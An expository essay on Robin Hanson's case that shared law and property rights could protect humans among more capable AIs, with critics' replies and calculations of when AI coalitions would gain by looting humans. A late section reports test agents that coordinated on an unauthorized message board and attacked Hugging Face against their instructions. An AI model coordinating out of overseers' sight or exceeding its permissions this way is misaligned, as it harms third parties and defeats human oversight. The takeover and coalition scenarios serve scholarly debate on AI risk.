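# Robin Hanson's case that law, trade and property rights can protect humans among AIs

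## What Hanson claims and how he came to it

Robin Hanson is an American economist who has argued since 1994 that humans can live safely among machines far more capable than themselves, as long as both live under the same law. He thinks the machines must respect property and keep contracts, as strangers in a large city mostly do, but need not care about humans or share human tastes and morals. Humans would then be like retirees, who earn little but keep what they own.

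Many people who write about the dangers of advanced AI think, unlike Hanson, that safety depends on value alignment, which means making an AI want what humans want, or what is good for them, rather than making it obey rules. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and Hanson's main opponent since 2008, expects a superhuman AI built under anything like present conditions to kill everyone. In 2023 he called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to AI research.

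Hanson is an associate professor at George Mason University who came to economics late. His university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy, nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, and a doctorate in social science. He has described those nine years as AI research, and he came away thinking that designing an intelligent system from scratch may be one of the hardest tasks people face. He is a pioneer of prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Much of his writing on AI first appeared on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and his longest work on a world run by machines is the book *The Age of Em* (2016).

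### Law before values

Hanson put the claim most directly in a blog post of 10 October 2009, "Prefer Law to Values". It is the earliest of the main pieces on AI alignment that Richard Hanania listed in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* (2023), his interview with Hanson. Two conversations prompted the post. Hanson had asked his undergraduates in law and economics what sort of robots they would choose, and most wanted weak robots that were stupid, short-lived, easy to kill and without values of their own. When he asked what should happen if he became a robot, they answered that he should lose every human privilege. At a workshop that month, about two dozen people who had thought hard about the subject mostly accepted the idea of powerful, high-status robots, but agreed it was very important for them to have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were focusing on the wrong thing.

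Hanson argues by analogy with emigration. Someone who had to move to another country would want to be near people she already knows and likes. Beyond that, she would ask whether anyone there would pay for her skills, whether good things were cheap, and whether she could expect to keep her life and belongings. She would be unlikely to seek a nation of sickly and dim people so that she could stand above them, and she would not choose by reading an international survey of values. Hanson applies the same criteria to immigrants, and then to robots.

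Hanson divides the future into two periods. In the first, machines are roughly as capable as humans, or moderately more so, and he compares them to immigrants who trade with the natives. He argues that humans should then want machines to be as capable as possible and peaceful enough to settle disputes in court. More capable machines have more to offer in trade, and if a machine pursues its goals mainly by buying from willing sellers, the sellers have little reason to worry about what those goals are.

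Once machines are vastly more capable than people, humans will have few skills left to sell. Hanson then compares them to someone choosing a country to retire in, who can ignore the local job market but needs low prices and neighbors who will not rob her. He expects that if the machines keep the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves, humans could have a long and prosperous future in a civilization they no longer run. Their savings would buy them a comfortable place in it, though not a central one.

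Hanson accepts that newcomers' values still matter somewhat. People may dislike newcomers who crowd their hiking trails, and may welcome those who share their taste in food, because demand brings more of that food to local shops. He considers such effects small compared with peace and productivity. He also acknowledges the larger worries that numerous immigrants in a democracy could vote away the law under which the natives prosper, and that very unhappy ones could revolt. Fifteen years earlier, he had written that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification once minds could copy themselves.

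Hanson's case rests on a distinction between what a machine wants and how it goes about getting it. A person's house might stand on land that two machines could each use for a data center. One machine leaves the house alone because it is fond of the owner. The other has no feelings about the owner but wants the land, so it offers to buy it. If the owner refuses, it buys a plot elsewhere, because seizing the house would bring lawsuits and penalties and make others wary of trading with it. Value alignment aims to produce the first kind of machine, but Hanson thinks the second is good enough to live alongside.

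One reader objected under the post that engineers who can make a machine value obedience to the law can presumably give it other values too, and asked why they should stop at obedience. The objection has force if lawfulness is a value that somebody must install, and Hanson left that open in 2009 when he said he wanted "law-abiding" robots. He was clearer in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an essay published in Quillette in April 2023. Economists, he wrote there, think people seldom break the law mainly because of threats of legal punishment and social disapproval, rather than ingrained altruism or morality. On this reading, a machine obeys because of its situation, even if its makers failed to give it a good character.

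Hanson's hope also depends on AIs and humans sharing one set of rules and courts that keeps the peace among AIs, among humans, and between the two. If AIs dealt with each other under one code and with humans under another, they could drop the code they used with humans without disrupting their dealings with each other.

### From uploads to AIs

Hanson's argument began with computer copies of human brains. In *If Uploads Come First*, an article for the magazine Extropy, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if people learned to copy brains before they learned to write intelligent software. He called such a copy an upload, and later an em, short for brain emulation. An em is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. To make one, technicians would take a brain apart, record the state and connections of each small unit, such as a cell or synapse, and run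 a model of the whole on a computer. They would need a good account of how each unit responds to its neighbors, but no theory of how the brain as a whole thinks. Hanson compared the job to moving a program to a new machine without understanding the program.

Most of the article is about the economics of minds that can copy themselves cheaply, which would multiply and push wages down while total wealth rose. Near the end, Hanson considered whether ems might refuse to repay their loans and take everything by force. He answered by asking why short people do not rise up one night and kill the tall, and he noted that violence is more common between groups that live apart. He therefore recommended integration, with ems living and working among ordinary people and borrowing, lending and selling through the same institutions. He thought it might be unwise to banish them to space or the oceans, and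 especially unwise to impose heavy special taxes on them or treat them as property. If voters insisted that politicians act, he thought a tax on ems to compensate those who lost out would still be better than a ban.

Hanson discusses AI in the ordinary sense only in the notes to this part of the argument. A single sentence in one note extends the case for integration to any AI capable of wanting to revolt. In the next note, he recommends the same financial preparation whether AIs or ems come first, which is to hold a spread of assets and not rely on wages. The argument's origin in ems matters because an em starts out with the motives of the person scanned, and an AI need not. But Hanson expected lenders to favor the few people with the most extreme and pliable values, those willing to work for the least, and he expected copying to spread those values quickly. So even in 1994 he was proposing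 to live at peace with minds whose values had drifted far from the usual human ones.

By 2008 he had made the idea part of a theory of economic history. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he pointed out that world output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and doubles about every 15 years in the industrial one. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. He thought the most likely cause of such a jump was machines that could replace human labor, and that the most likely machines were ems. He expected that humans would not be all-powerful in that economy, but that robots well integrated into it would be unlikely to exterminate them, and that a small part of the new wealth would be enough for humans to live on comfortably.

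In the same year he argued with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias about foom, a very fast rise in one AI's abilities that lets it overpower everyone else. They discussed an imaginary firm, UberTool, whose costs fall so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence could persuade an investor that such a firm had even a tiny chance of succeeding. The dispute matters to his case for law because an AI with no rivals doesn't need to keep the peace with anyone.

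"Prefer Law to Values" came the next year and widened the argument from ems to robots of any kind. Its readers wanted to discuss extermination, and Hanson answered them a day later in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. He quoted his 1994 passage on short and tall people, then offered a closer comparison. Working people could, in principle, agree to kill today's retirees and divide up their property, but they do not. He saw no more reason for future robots to exterminate humans than for people now to exterminate everyone over 100. For this to hold, he said, the robots would have to stay well integrated into society and gain their power gradually and peacefully, respecting at each step the law that keeps the peace among humans and between humans and robots.

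In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers published a long analysis of a possible intelligence explosion. Hanson restated part of the idea in his reply, *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), where he said that the clashes Chalmers foresaw between more and less capable creatures are common between generations. Chalmers answered Hanson and the other contributors to a symposium of 26 papers in *The Singularity: A Reply*.

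Hanson returned to brain emulations, or "ems", in his book *The Age of Em*. He reasoned that ordinary humans would originally own everything the em economy grew from, so as a group they could keep substantial wealth in land, shares, bonds and patents. By 2022 he was writing mainly about AI again. In a post that June, which a reader excerpted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he compared worries about AI to the older worry that a country will admit too many foreigners or give its young people too much freedom to question tradition.

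Hanson's Quillette essay of April 2023 is his fullest version of the case as it applies to companies' AI products. He wrote that the most likely future looks like "lawful capitalism", in which many organizations supply many AIs, and competition and liability push them to make products that behave well. The makers and their customers roughly choose the values that show in an AI's behavior, and they pay for most of its mistakes. Firms therefore align AIs' values because buyers want them to, and Hanson does not ask for a guarantee of alignment in advance. He also argued that people should not enslave any AI that could plausibly resent it. Since easy copying would hold AI wages near the cost of running the AIs, owning them would be worth little, and humans could do well by owning other things.

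In May 2023 Hanson discussed his case with critics, including the researcher Katja Grace, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, his own list of appearances. In August he published a second Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), in which he urged people to let their artificial descendants choose what they will become. This goes further than tolerating odd values in a neighbor, because he holds that humans ought to let values drift. His biography, which he has updated since 2024, lists AI risk among his recent subjects but gives more prominence to falling fertility and what he calls cultural drift. He mentions no change of mind about AI in it.

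### How much he is promising

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson claims only "a reasonable hope" that ordinary humans become the retirees of the new world. In the April 2023 essay, he accepts that a coalition of AIs and their allies might seize human property and leave most people dead or starving. He writes that such seizures have happened before and remain possible "with or without AI".

Hanson's most confident estimate, as Hanania reports it, is that a fast AI takeoff ("foom") has a less than 1% chance of ending the world. This estimate leaves out slower ways for humans to lose their property or their lives. In the same interview, Hanson predicts that artificial life will eventually take over the Earth and that its later rulers will probably not be much like humans. He thinks humans could lose control peacefully and keep their pensions.

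He is also vague about how long the arrangement would last. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he said that ems run so fast that their whole era might take only a year or two of ordinary time, and that he didn't know what would come afterward. A human retiree who lived for decades would therefore have to keep her property through at least one further upheaval.

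For the hope to come true, three things have to hold:

- Strong agents have reason to spare weak owners, even when they could take what the owners have.
- There are many such agents, and they live under one law that also covers humans.
- What humans own when their wages disappear is enough to live well on.

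## Why strong agents might leave a weak minority's property alone

Hanson thinks AIs would need to form a coalition to rob humans, and that its members would have reason to fear one another afterward. He lays out this argument in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, starting from his 1994 passage about short people killing the tall.

Organizing a majority to rob any small group, such as retirees or the idle rich, would take a lot of effort, so the victims would have to own enough to make it worthwhile. Once people had succeeded together, they would find it easier to combine again, and each looter would have to worry about being in the next group robbed. In the 1994 version, Hanson imagined tall people being robbed one week and blond people the next. He thinks this fear would make people much less willing to join the first robbery.

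Integration further discourages robbery. People who live and work among their would-be robbers hear of the plan early and can retaliate against whoever proposed it, suggest another group to rob instead, or fight. Robbing them would also disrupt their dealings with everyone else, and some of those people would object on their behalf.

A commenter under the post on Overcoming Bias replied that uploads would probably think and coordinate several thousand times faster than humans, so an attack would be under way before any human heard of it. If so, any warning would have to come from AIs that think as fast as the plotters and would lose something if humans were robbed.

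Katja Grace at first doubted that law could protect people from AIs far stronger than they are, but changed her mind somewhat after working out what law does. Her argument assumes that no single agent is stronger than all the others together. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants until a stronger one forms, and the fighting harms everyone. Law ends this when a very large group commits in advance to side with whoever is attacked. A robber then faces the whole group, so the victim's strength hardly matters.

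To get around this, plotters must win over agents who together hold most of the power, all at about the same time. Anyone they approach may report them, and may face punishment for keeping quiet. The more people they recruit, the more likely they are to be found out. Grace saw nothing specific to humans in this. On her account, this still works when many people are powerless, as long as enough powerful agents uphold the law. Three AIs with as much power as everyone else combined would be more dangerous than millions of AIs with the same total power, because three can conspire more easily.

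Grace also thought this protection would fail if the line between humans and AIs were a Schelling point for where law stops, meaning a place that many parties could settle on without talking because each expects the others to see it as the obvious one. Plotters would then hardly need to recruit, because each AI would expect the others to take its side and would have less fear of punishment. It would also have less fear of being robbed next, since robbing humans would look like a special case. Grace therefore hoped for a great variety of robots and human-machine mixtures, with trade and friendship across the line, and she thought separate laws for the two groups would be a terrible mistake.

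Hanson, in *Chalmers Reply #2*, likewise wanted to make the line between "them" and "us" less salient. His main practical proposal was to strictly enforce retirement and bequest contracts, through which older generations save for their later years and pay younger ones to maintain particular loyalties. He expected later generations to hesitate to break these contracts because so much else would depend on the same practice. An AI that canceled a human's pension would give everyone else with a long-term contract a reason to worry.

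### When looting would pay

A simple calculation, offered only as an illustration, shows how much fear the argument needs. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth and AIs own the rest. The AIs seize the human share and divide it in proportion to what each already holds, so an AI that had 100 now has 100/(1 − *h*). Each looter then runs a risk *q* of losing everything in a later round. Leaving aside other costs, and any winnings from later rounds, its expected wealth is

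100 × (1 − *q*)/(1 − *h*).

Looting raises an AI's expected wealth above 100 only if *q*, the risk of later ruin, is less than *h*, the share of all wealth that humans own. If humans own 1% of everything, looting raises the AI's wealth from 100 to about 101, and a 1% risk of ruin is enough to deter it. If humans own half, looting doubles the AI's wealth, and deterring it takes a 50% risk.

AIs would therefore gain the most from taking human property early on, while humans still own most things, but early AIs may be too weak to take it. The dangerous period would come if they grew strong enough while the human share was still large. A clear distinction between humans and AIs increases the danger at any date because it pushes *q* toward zero, and then even a 1% share is worth taking if the attack itself takes few resources.

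The deterrent is weaker if an AI also counts what it could win in later rounds. If those rounds only move property around among the AIs, an AI with an average chance of being robbed can expect to break even on them and keep what it took from the humans. The prospect of later rounds deters that AI only if it dislikes risk or if looting destroys wealth. As before, the average looter ends up poorer if the looting destroys more than a share *h* of all wealth. If humans hold 1% of all wealth, a panic that destroyed 2% would leave the average looter poorer.

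Guive Assadi expects the damage from expropriation to be large. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells AI laboratories training environments for their models. In *The case for AI property rights*, he points to War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921 that nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and eliminated private trade. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. A world war and a civil war caused some of this damage. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people who ran the farms and factories, and taking it from people who produce nothing might alarm producers much less.

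### Punishment or kindness

Hanson's argument assumes that people obey the law more out of fear of punishment than out of kindness. In support, his April 2023 Quillette essay pointed out that even the most powerful organizations usually look for broad support and some assurance of peace afterward. He also expected AIs to think roughly like humans, because they would have to fit into jobs and roles that humans had shaped.

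The premise is hard to test because people who refrain from robbing retirees also tend to care about some of them. A commenter on Overcoming Bias made this point to Hanson in 2009, noting that voters value their sick and weak relatives. Grace saw the same difficulty and looked for cases where sympathy was missing. She thought sociopaths are almost as safe to be around as other people, though they cheat more. But they live among people who feel sympathy, so they are poor evidence about a society without it. She preferred to look at groups that most people would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. Her impression, which she had not looked into extensively, was that these groups suffer badly but still fare much better than they would without law.

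Assadi adds evidence from anthropology. According to Christopher Boehm, a successful hunter among hunter-gatherers has to hand over his kill to the group. If he refuses, the others ridicule and shun him, and occasionally some of them ambush and murder him. Secure private property is thus a fairly late arrangement, with little basis in instinct. That supports Hanson's emphasis on institutions, though the people who built them also had ordinary human sympathies.

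The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a different doubt in a 2024 essay. He thinks Hanson too readily assumes that legal and social incentives will still protect humans "if the AIs have most of the hard power". Human police officers and soldiers enforce the law now, but once AIs control most of the weapons, only other AIs can credibly threaten an AI that robs a human. Hanson's scheme allows for this. As one of the 2009 commenters explained it, the AIs that punish a lawbreaker face punishment themselves if they don't, and none of them dares to change the system because they fear what the next change would bring. But this protects humans only if the punishing AIs treat robbing a human as a crime.

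A reader of Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson by comparing AIs to clever people, who could perhaps defeat everyone else in a fight but never try, because they do not see themselves as one group. AIs might be just as divided. Another reader answered that humans could fare just as badly even if AIs never united against them. The second reader has a point, since AIs that disagree about everything else could still agree that any of them may take human property.

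### The hen and the ice cream seller

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs would probably take this view. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they say that an AI that stole from humans would no more get a reputation as a thief among other AIs than a man who takes eggs from a hen in his own barn gets one among his neighbors. Two AIs could promise to leave each other's belongings alone without also agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans. They would find such promises easier to trust if they could inspect each other's minds. *On Owning Galaxies*, a critical essay on what AI shareholders can expect, also argues that humans would not be parties to the agreements that AIs reach with one another.

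In the terms of the illustration above, the farmer's *q* is zero, because nobody who sees him collect the eggs expects him to take his neighbor's furniture next.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose founders give most of the property to mice. The mice decide all important matters by running across a board with the options written on it, and the human residents are supposed to obey. Nobody can say when the arrangement would break down or what would replace it, but it is safe to predict that the humans would end up with nearly all the power. Yudkowsky and Soares think human ownership of a world full of superhuman AIs would be unstable for the same reason.

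Assadi objects to such comparisons, arguing that the main reason humans do not bargain with animals is that animals cannot understand an offer. He borrows Grace's example that people would gladly hire ants to clean the insides of pipes if they could explain the job. Humans can understand an offer from an AI. As an example of parties that share a language but differ in ability, he suggests Amazon and a man selling ice cream on the beach. The man could not follow Amazon's legal structure or its software, yet Amazon leaves his cart alone.

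Assadi thinks the ice cream seller is safe because he and Amazon hold their property under the same system. He also asks why the other 49 American states don't amend the constitution and divide up Alaska's wealth of about a trillion dollars. They could easily win a war over it. He thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would feel that their own property was secure afterward. If AIs could legally earn and own things within the human system, they too would have savings to protect. Assadi expects this to hold even when humans do no work and live entirely on what they own.

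Filan questioned the comparison with Alaskans, because Alaskans work and other Americans can easily imagine being in their place. AIs could take property only from those who produce nothing, which would not threaten a working AI. Assadi replied that AIs also become obsolete. An older model that had saved its wages and then lost its job to a newer one would be in the same position as the humans, so it would not want a rule that allowed robbing the unproductive. This is his best argument, because it gives some AIs a reason to side with humans. It holds only if AIs build up their own savings, expect better AIs to replace them, and cannot upgrade themselves to keep pace.

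Filan then asked about AIs so good that nothing would ever replace them. Assadi thought they might still hold back, for fear that weaker AIs would strike or demand higher pay. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi answered that the weaker ones might blow up the computers first. In that scenario, humans would depend on AIs deterring each other with threats.

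Filan's hardest question was why, if the strong spare the weak to set a good example for those who are stronger still, few people who expect powerful AIs have stopped eating pork. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about how future AIs will treat them, whereas every AI will know that other AIs are coming, and that pigs don't respect anyone's rights in return. But many people who do worry about AI still eat meat, and Assadi said that perhaps he should go back to being a vegetarian.

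History partly supports Assadi. He notes that some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and that the rulers of Hyderabad lost theirs only in 1948, after the British had left. But conquerors have often found it useful to leave local rulers in place. Assadi told Filan that the Spanish gave the Aztec royal family noble titles because this made Mexico easier to run. Humans with nothing to contribute could not count on being useful to AIs in that way.

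The Cherokees' experience is more troubling for Hanson. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native American tribes to take up modern farming, so that they would need less land and could give up the rest. The Cherokees did so, adopted a government similar to the American one, and had treaties with the federal government. White settlers moved onto their land anyway, and under Andrew Jackson the federal government took it and sent the Cherokees to Oklahoma. Assadi considers this a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises and the wars against them became costlier. He blames racist ideology and a shortage of police, and does not expect AIs to repeat the error. But the settlers had little reason to fear for their own farms, because they were plainly distinct from the Cherokees and other tribes had the most to fear from the precedent.

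Assadi told Filan that he would put the risk of a disaster on the scale of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10% even if people followed his advice, and at perhaps twice that if they did not. Filan suggested that many AIs might each have a small chance of starting to seize property, and that once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning". The chain reaction that is supposed to deter the first seizure would also make a single seizure very hard to contain.

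### Caplan's time objection

A small risk matters more the longer it lasts. In the 2009 discussion on Overcoming Bias, one commenter defended Hanson by arguing that an individual's chance of dying by violence in the twentieth century was small compared with ordinary medical risks, even though governments may have killed some 250 million of their own people. Another pointed out that humans have to be exterminated only once.

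The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, illustrated this worry with a calculation in his 2016 review of The Age of Em for Econlib. Ems would live through millennia in one human year, so even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, Caplan wrote, the chance per human year would be around 40%.

Caplan did not show how he reached 40%. If each generation carries the same independent 0.5% risk, the chance of at least one expropriation in *n* generations is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which reaches 40% after about 100 generations. At a thousand times human speed and 25 years to a generation, a human year contains only 40 generations, which gives about 18%. To reach 40% in a year, ems would have to run about 2.5 times as fast as that or have shorter generations. Even at the lower figure, the risk compounds to about 98% over a retirement of 20 human years. Keeping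 the total below 10% would require a risk per generation of about 0.013%.

The risk could fall over time if respect for old contracts became more entrenched with each generation, as Hanson hopes, but Caplan expects it to rise. In a later summary of his criticisms, *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he wrote that within a few of their own generations ems would develop a separate identity and social network, while humans owned most of the wealth and contributed nothing. Looting is most profitable under these conditions, when the two groups are clearly divided and there is a lot to take. Caplan doubts that ems will ever exist, and he thinks that if they did, their makers would choose docile people to copy and humans would stay in charge. His calculation is meant to show what follows if ems are as human as Hanson supposes. It would apply equally to any other fast minds that had many chances in a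 human year to form a coalition.

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that Caplan had taken him to be offering more reassurance than he could. He said he had offered hope with few guarantees, and almost nothing beyond the em era's year or two. He did not dispute Caplan's arithmetic. Caplan answered on Econlib that he had not asked for guarantees. He said his numbers implied that humans would probably be wiped out about a year into the em era, within the period Hanson was describing, and he wanted to know whether they were wrong, and why.

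## Whether there will be many AIs under one law

An AI stronger than everyone else combined would not need to fear the law, because nobody could punish it. The law's power to deter weakens well before that point. Suppose an AI can safely break the law once it and its allies hold just over half of all power, and that each ally it approaches has a 5% chance of reporting it. An AI with 40% of all power needs one ally with a little more than 10%, and it has a 95% chance of recruiting that ally in secret. An AI with 1% needs 50 allies of its own size, and the chance that none of them reports it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Hanson's case therefore depends on AI improving gradually and being controlled by many different parties.

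### Small steps or one leap

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in 2008. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson described Yudkowsky as fearing that an AI so weak that few people had heard of it would suddenly improve itself and take over the world after a weekend. Hanson objected that this does not fit what economists know about growth. Most innovation has consisted of small improvements scattered across many industries and places, and people have shared even the largest innovations widely enough for most of the world to gain. He allows that humans displaced the species most like them, but attributes this exception to those species being unable to share innovations well.

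Hanson gave some of his evidence in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. A graph of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800 is fairly smooth, and its biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. Citations of academic papers show a similar pattern in every field, with the most cited papers receiving a fairly small fraction of all citations. Hanson accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a jump, but he thought computing had produced comparable jumps for 70 years. Big ideas usually need many small ones before they work, which smooths progress. He also expected intelligence to consist of many tools, none of them fully general.

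Yudkowsky answered that human brains, which nobody could redesign, had produced all of this history. An AI that does AI research improves the thing that makes the improvements. He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to further improvements worth *k* times as much, an initial gain of 1 grows to 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. At *k* = 0.5 the total is 2, and at *k* = 0.9 it is 10. Once *k* reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and how fast it rises depends on how long each round takes.

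Hanson accepts the idea of feedback, since a growing economy also uses its output to improve itself. But he doubts that a single project could contain the whole feedback loop, because it would have to be better than the rest of the world at making nearly everything it needs. In 2019 he said he would be influenced by examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or by evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains.

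One reader of Hanson's blog drew the opposite lesson from history. Humans began as perhaps a few thousand individuals in East Africa, farming began among at most a million or so people in Mesopotamia, and industry began among a few million in Britain. Each group's way of life then took over most of the world. Hanson can reply that other countries copied the steam engine, but copying helps only those who are able to do it. If AIs can share innovations with each other that humans cannot use, humans would be in a position closer to that of the species the first humans displaced, even if no single AI got far ahead of the others.

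### Several AIs that act as one

Several AIs might not stay separate. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggest that rival AIs could jointly build a successor that represents all their goals, or fuse their minds to avoid harmful competition. They also think one AI might get far enough ahead to control the world, though they find it hard to predict whether either outcome will happen.

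They count any number of copies as one AI if the copies don't seriously compete with each other. This is also the right way to count for Hanson's purposes, because even a million copies that want the same thing will not report one another.

AIs that remained separate might still read each other's minds, or redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. Humans could not join in, because they could not design a trustworthy mind or tell an honest proposal from a swindle. In the illustration above, a plotter who could see in advance which AIs would report it would approach only the others, and recruiting 50 allies would carry little more risk than recruiting one. Mind reading could also help the law, since AIs that wanted to stop a plot could look for plotters. The effect on human safety would depend on whether those AIs cared about plots against humans.

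### Making developers pay for near misses

Hanson would reduce the risk of foom by making AI developers pay for harm from smaller accidents that resemble it, since courts cannot fine anyone for human extinction. *Foom Liability*, his 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, argues that a takeover requires so many things to go wrong in sequence that there should be many near misses for each catastrophe. For example, an AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners but lack the abilities to do much damage.

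He proposed strict liability, which means that the owner pays even if the owner was careful. The law already treats people who use dynamite or keep tigers in this way. The damages would be

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ,

where *H* is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers choose *M*, an amount above zero, and *F*, a multiplier above 1. *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, worked on a wide range of tasks, deceived people on purpose, had a negligent owner, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole from others. If *M* is $1 million, *F* is 2 and the victims lose $10 million, the owner owes $11 million when none of the signs is present, $176 million with four, and about $2.8 billion with all eight. Since few firms could pay the largest awards, Hanson would make them buy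 insurance.

Yudkowsky said he could see the scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide. The law professor Gabriel Weil later made a related proposal to change the law so that people could sue AI companies over disasters that were nearly catastrophic. He compared it with Hanson's in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024).

Peter McCluskey, an investor and blogger, at first thought Hanson's scheme amounted to a near-total ban on advanced AI, but he came to prefer it to any ban or pause he thought likely. He wanted the most ambitious laboratories to carry insurance against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, partly because insurers would have better reasons than politicians to study the risks. He guessed that liability would provide about a tenth of the ideal incentive, since no company could pay for the worst accidents.

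Assuming some international agreement on the rules, McCluskey thought the most likely result, at 55%, was a ban that some developers would evade. It would give safety researchers one to five more years, but also give reckless developers a better chance of building advanced AI first. He put the chance of an important safety benefit at only 5%, which he still considered a lot given how bad the situation looked. He also saw a 10% chance that insurance costs would leave AI to a few rich companies. That outcome would be awkward for Hanson, because his remedy for one developer getting too far ahead could leave fewer developers able to check it.

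### What had happened by late 2026

No single developer had taken over by late 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had public models of similar strength, which fits Hanson's expectations much better than an obscure project taking over in a weekend would. But the leading laboratories also had stronger unreleased models, so comparisons of public models could miss a lead. Hanson's argument also needs power to be spread more widely than among three strong companies.

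Some evidence also supports the feedback that Yudkowsky predicted. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator of AI, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from growing over the next year. Estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and the main estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other laboratories' models.

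A doubling of pace is far from a weekend takeover, but it could still produce a large lead if rivals did not speed up too. Suppose one laboratory works at *s* times the old pace and its rivals can copy anything it did more than *L* months ago. Its lead cannot exceed what it did in the last *L* months, which is *s* × *L* months of progress at the old pace. With a six-month delay, the lead is at most one year of such progress if the laboratory works at twice the old pace, and at most 50 years if it works at 100 times the old pace. Hanson expects *s* to stay modest and copying to be quick, while Yudkowsky expects *s* to grow so large that even a short delay is decisive.

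METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does not settle how quickly rivals can copy a developer's methods. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. If that was the reason, Anthropic's methods would be useful to others, as Hanson would expect, but Anthropic was also keeping at least some of them secret.

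AIs that are set up separately may still act together. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents planned the attack together over several days on a message board that nobody had authorized. According to Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents were in contact, although OpenAI had placed them in separate environments.

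This weakens the hope that large conspiracies among AIs will be slow or hard to organize. It is weaker evidence about AIs that have something to lose, because these agents all worked for one company and owned nothing, so they had no savings or contracts at risk. AIs with different owners and property of their own might be more willing to report one another, but nobody has tested this on a large scale. The attack also resembles the kind of near miss that Hanson wanted to make expensive, because agents acting against their instructions harmed a company that did not own them.

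### The order of arrival

Hanson expected AI to progress much more slowly than it has. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), he said he had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialties had come in 20 years. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human ability. At that rate, AI would take 200 to 400 years to reach human ability, and he expected ems (emulated human brains) within about a century. Instead, ordinary AI is already speeding up AI research, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

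Hanson thought ems would fit into existing jobs and institutions because they would be so like people. Old ems would retire and run slowly, and they would share humans' interest in keeping the em world stable. If ordinary AI replaced humans directly, he expected a more jarring change, in which new arrangements were more likely to replace the existing ones wholesale. So by his own account, the way AI has actually developed puts human property at greater risk. Today's AIs learn from human writing and do human jobs, which may soften the change, but their makers still have to decide what legal position they will have.

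### Bringing AIs under the same law

AIs already work inside human institutions, but only as property. They cannot own anything, make a binding contract or sue. Hanson opposes leaving capable AIs in that position if they could resent it, and he also opposes moving them into a separate society. He argues that AIs would lose little by abandoning human law if they owned nothing under it or had their own courts. Guive Assadi wants AIs to own property for the same reason.

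The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein reach a similar policy by another route. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model humans and AIs as two players who can each attack the other or ignore it. An attack by humans means shutting the AIs down or retraining them, and an attack by AIs means permanently disempowering humans. The payoffs are as follows:

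| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This game between humans and AIs is a prisoner's dilemma. If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the AIs do not attack, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Humans therefore do better by attacking in either case, and so do the AIs. The result is war, although both would prefer peace. Threatening AIs with punishment helps little, because an AI whose goals differ from its owner's already expects the owner to shut it down. A promise not to shut it down isn't credible, since humans would gain by breaking it.

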